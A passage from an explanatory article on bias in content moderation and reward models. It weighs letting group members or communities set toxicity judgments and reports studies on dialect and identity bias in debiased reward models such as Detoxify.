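Another option is to ask **members of the group concerned**. They are more likely to understand the dialect, the reclaimed word or the veiled insult, and they bear the consequences of a mistake. Mire and colleagues favour giving African American English speakers decision-making power over how models treat their dialect. But members may disagree with each other, and someone has to decide who counts as a member and whose view prevails when a post concerns two groups. These raters are also harder to recruit, and they have to read abuse aimed at their own group. Prompting a reward model to judge as a member of the group is not an adequate substitute. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that such prompting was not enough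 to correct this.

A third approach is to let **each community set its own content policy**. An LGBTQ+ forum could allow reclaimed slurs that a school's website bans, and a guard model that reads the policy could apply either rule. The setting gives the model some of the context that a single post lacks. However, a community can also write a policy that permits abuse of outsiders, and a model that misreads a dialect will misapply even a good policy. A general chatbot has no single community to write its rules, so its developer writes them for everyone.

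The choice depends on the use. A forum can combine the last two approaches by writing its own policy and having affected members label the difficult cases. For a general chatbot, raters may disagree less than their labels indicate. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, raters who were told a tweet's dialect were less likely to call it offensive than a separate group who were not, so some of the labels probably reflect a misunderstanding rather than a considered view of what is offensive. Telling raters the dialect takes little effort and would correct some labels without requiring a decision about whose values to follow. It would not settle real disagreements, such as whether an outsider may ever quote a slur.

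### What debiased rewards have achieved

Developers have reduced some of these biases, but there is little evidence that models trained on the corrected rewards are less biased as a result. The reward model behind Reinforce-Detoxify was designed to be less biased against identity mentions, but this remained mostly a goal. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports reducing several biases in current reward models. Others were harder to reduce, including a preference for the writing style of particular models, which was too entangled with content for a simple correction. The same may well be true of dialect. In Elle's tests of ten reward models, a fixed bonus for African American English would have reduced the gap on algorithm problems but widened it on planning problems.

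A reward model can score well on a general test and still be biased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined five reward models closely and found that the one with the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

The "unbiased" version of Detoxify shows why developers should check the gap between paired sentences, not only the individual scores. As a detector, it is better on "You're white", which it scores at 0.25, compared with 0.88 from the ordinary version. But it still scores "You're black" at 0.89, so the gap between the two sentences grows from 0.10 to 0.64. With β at 0.1, training against the ordinary version would cut the odds of "You're black" relative to "You're white" by a factor of about 2.6, compared with more than 500 for the "unbiased" version.
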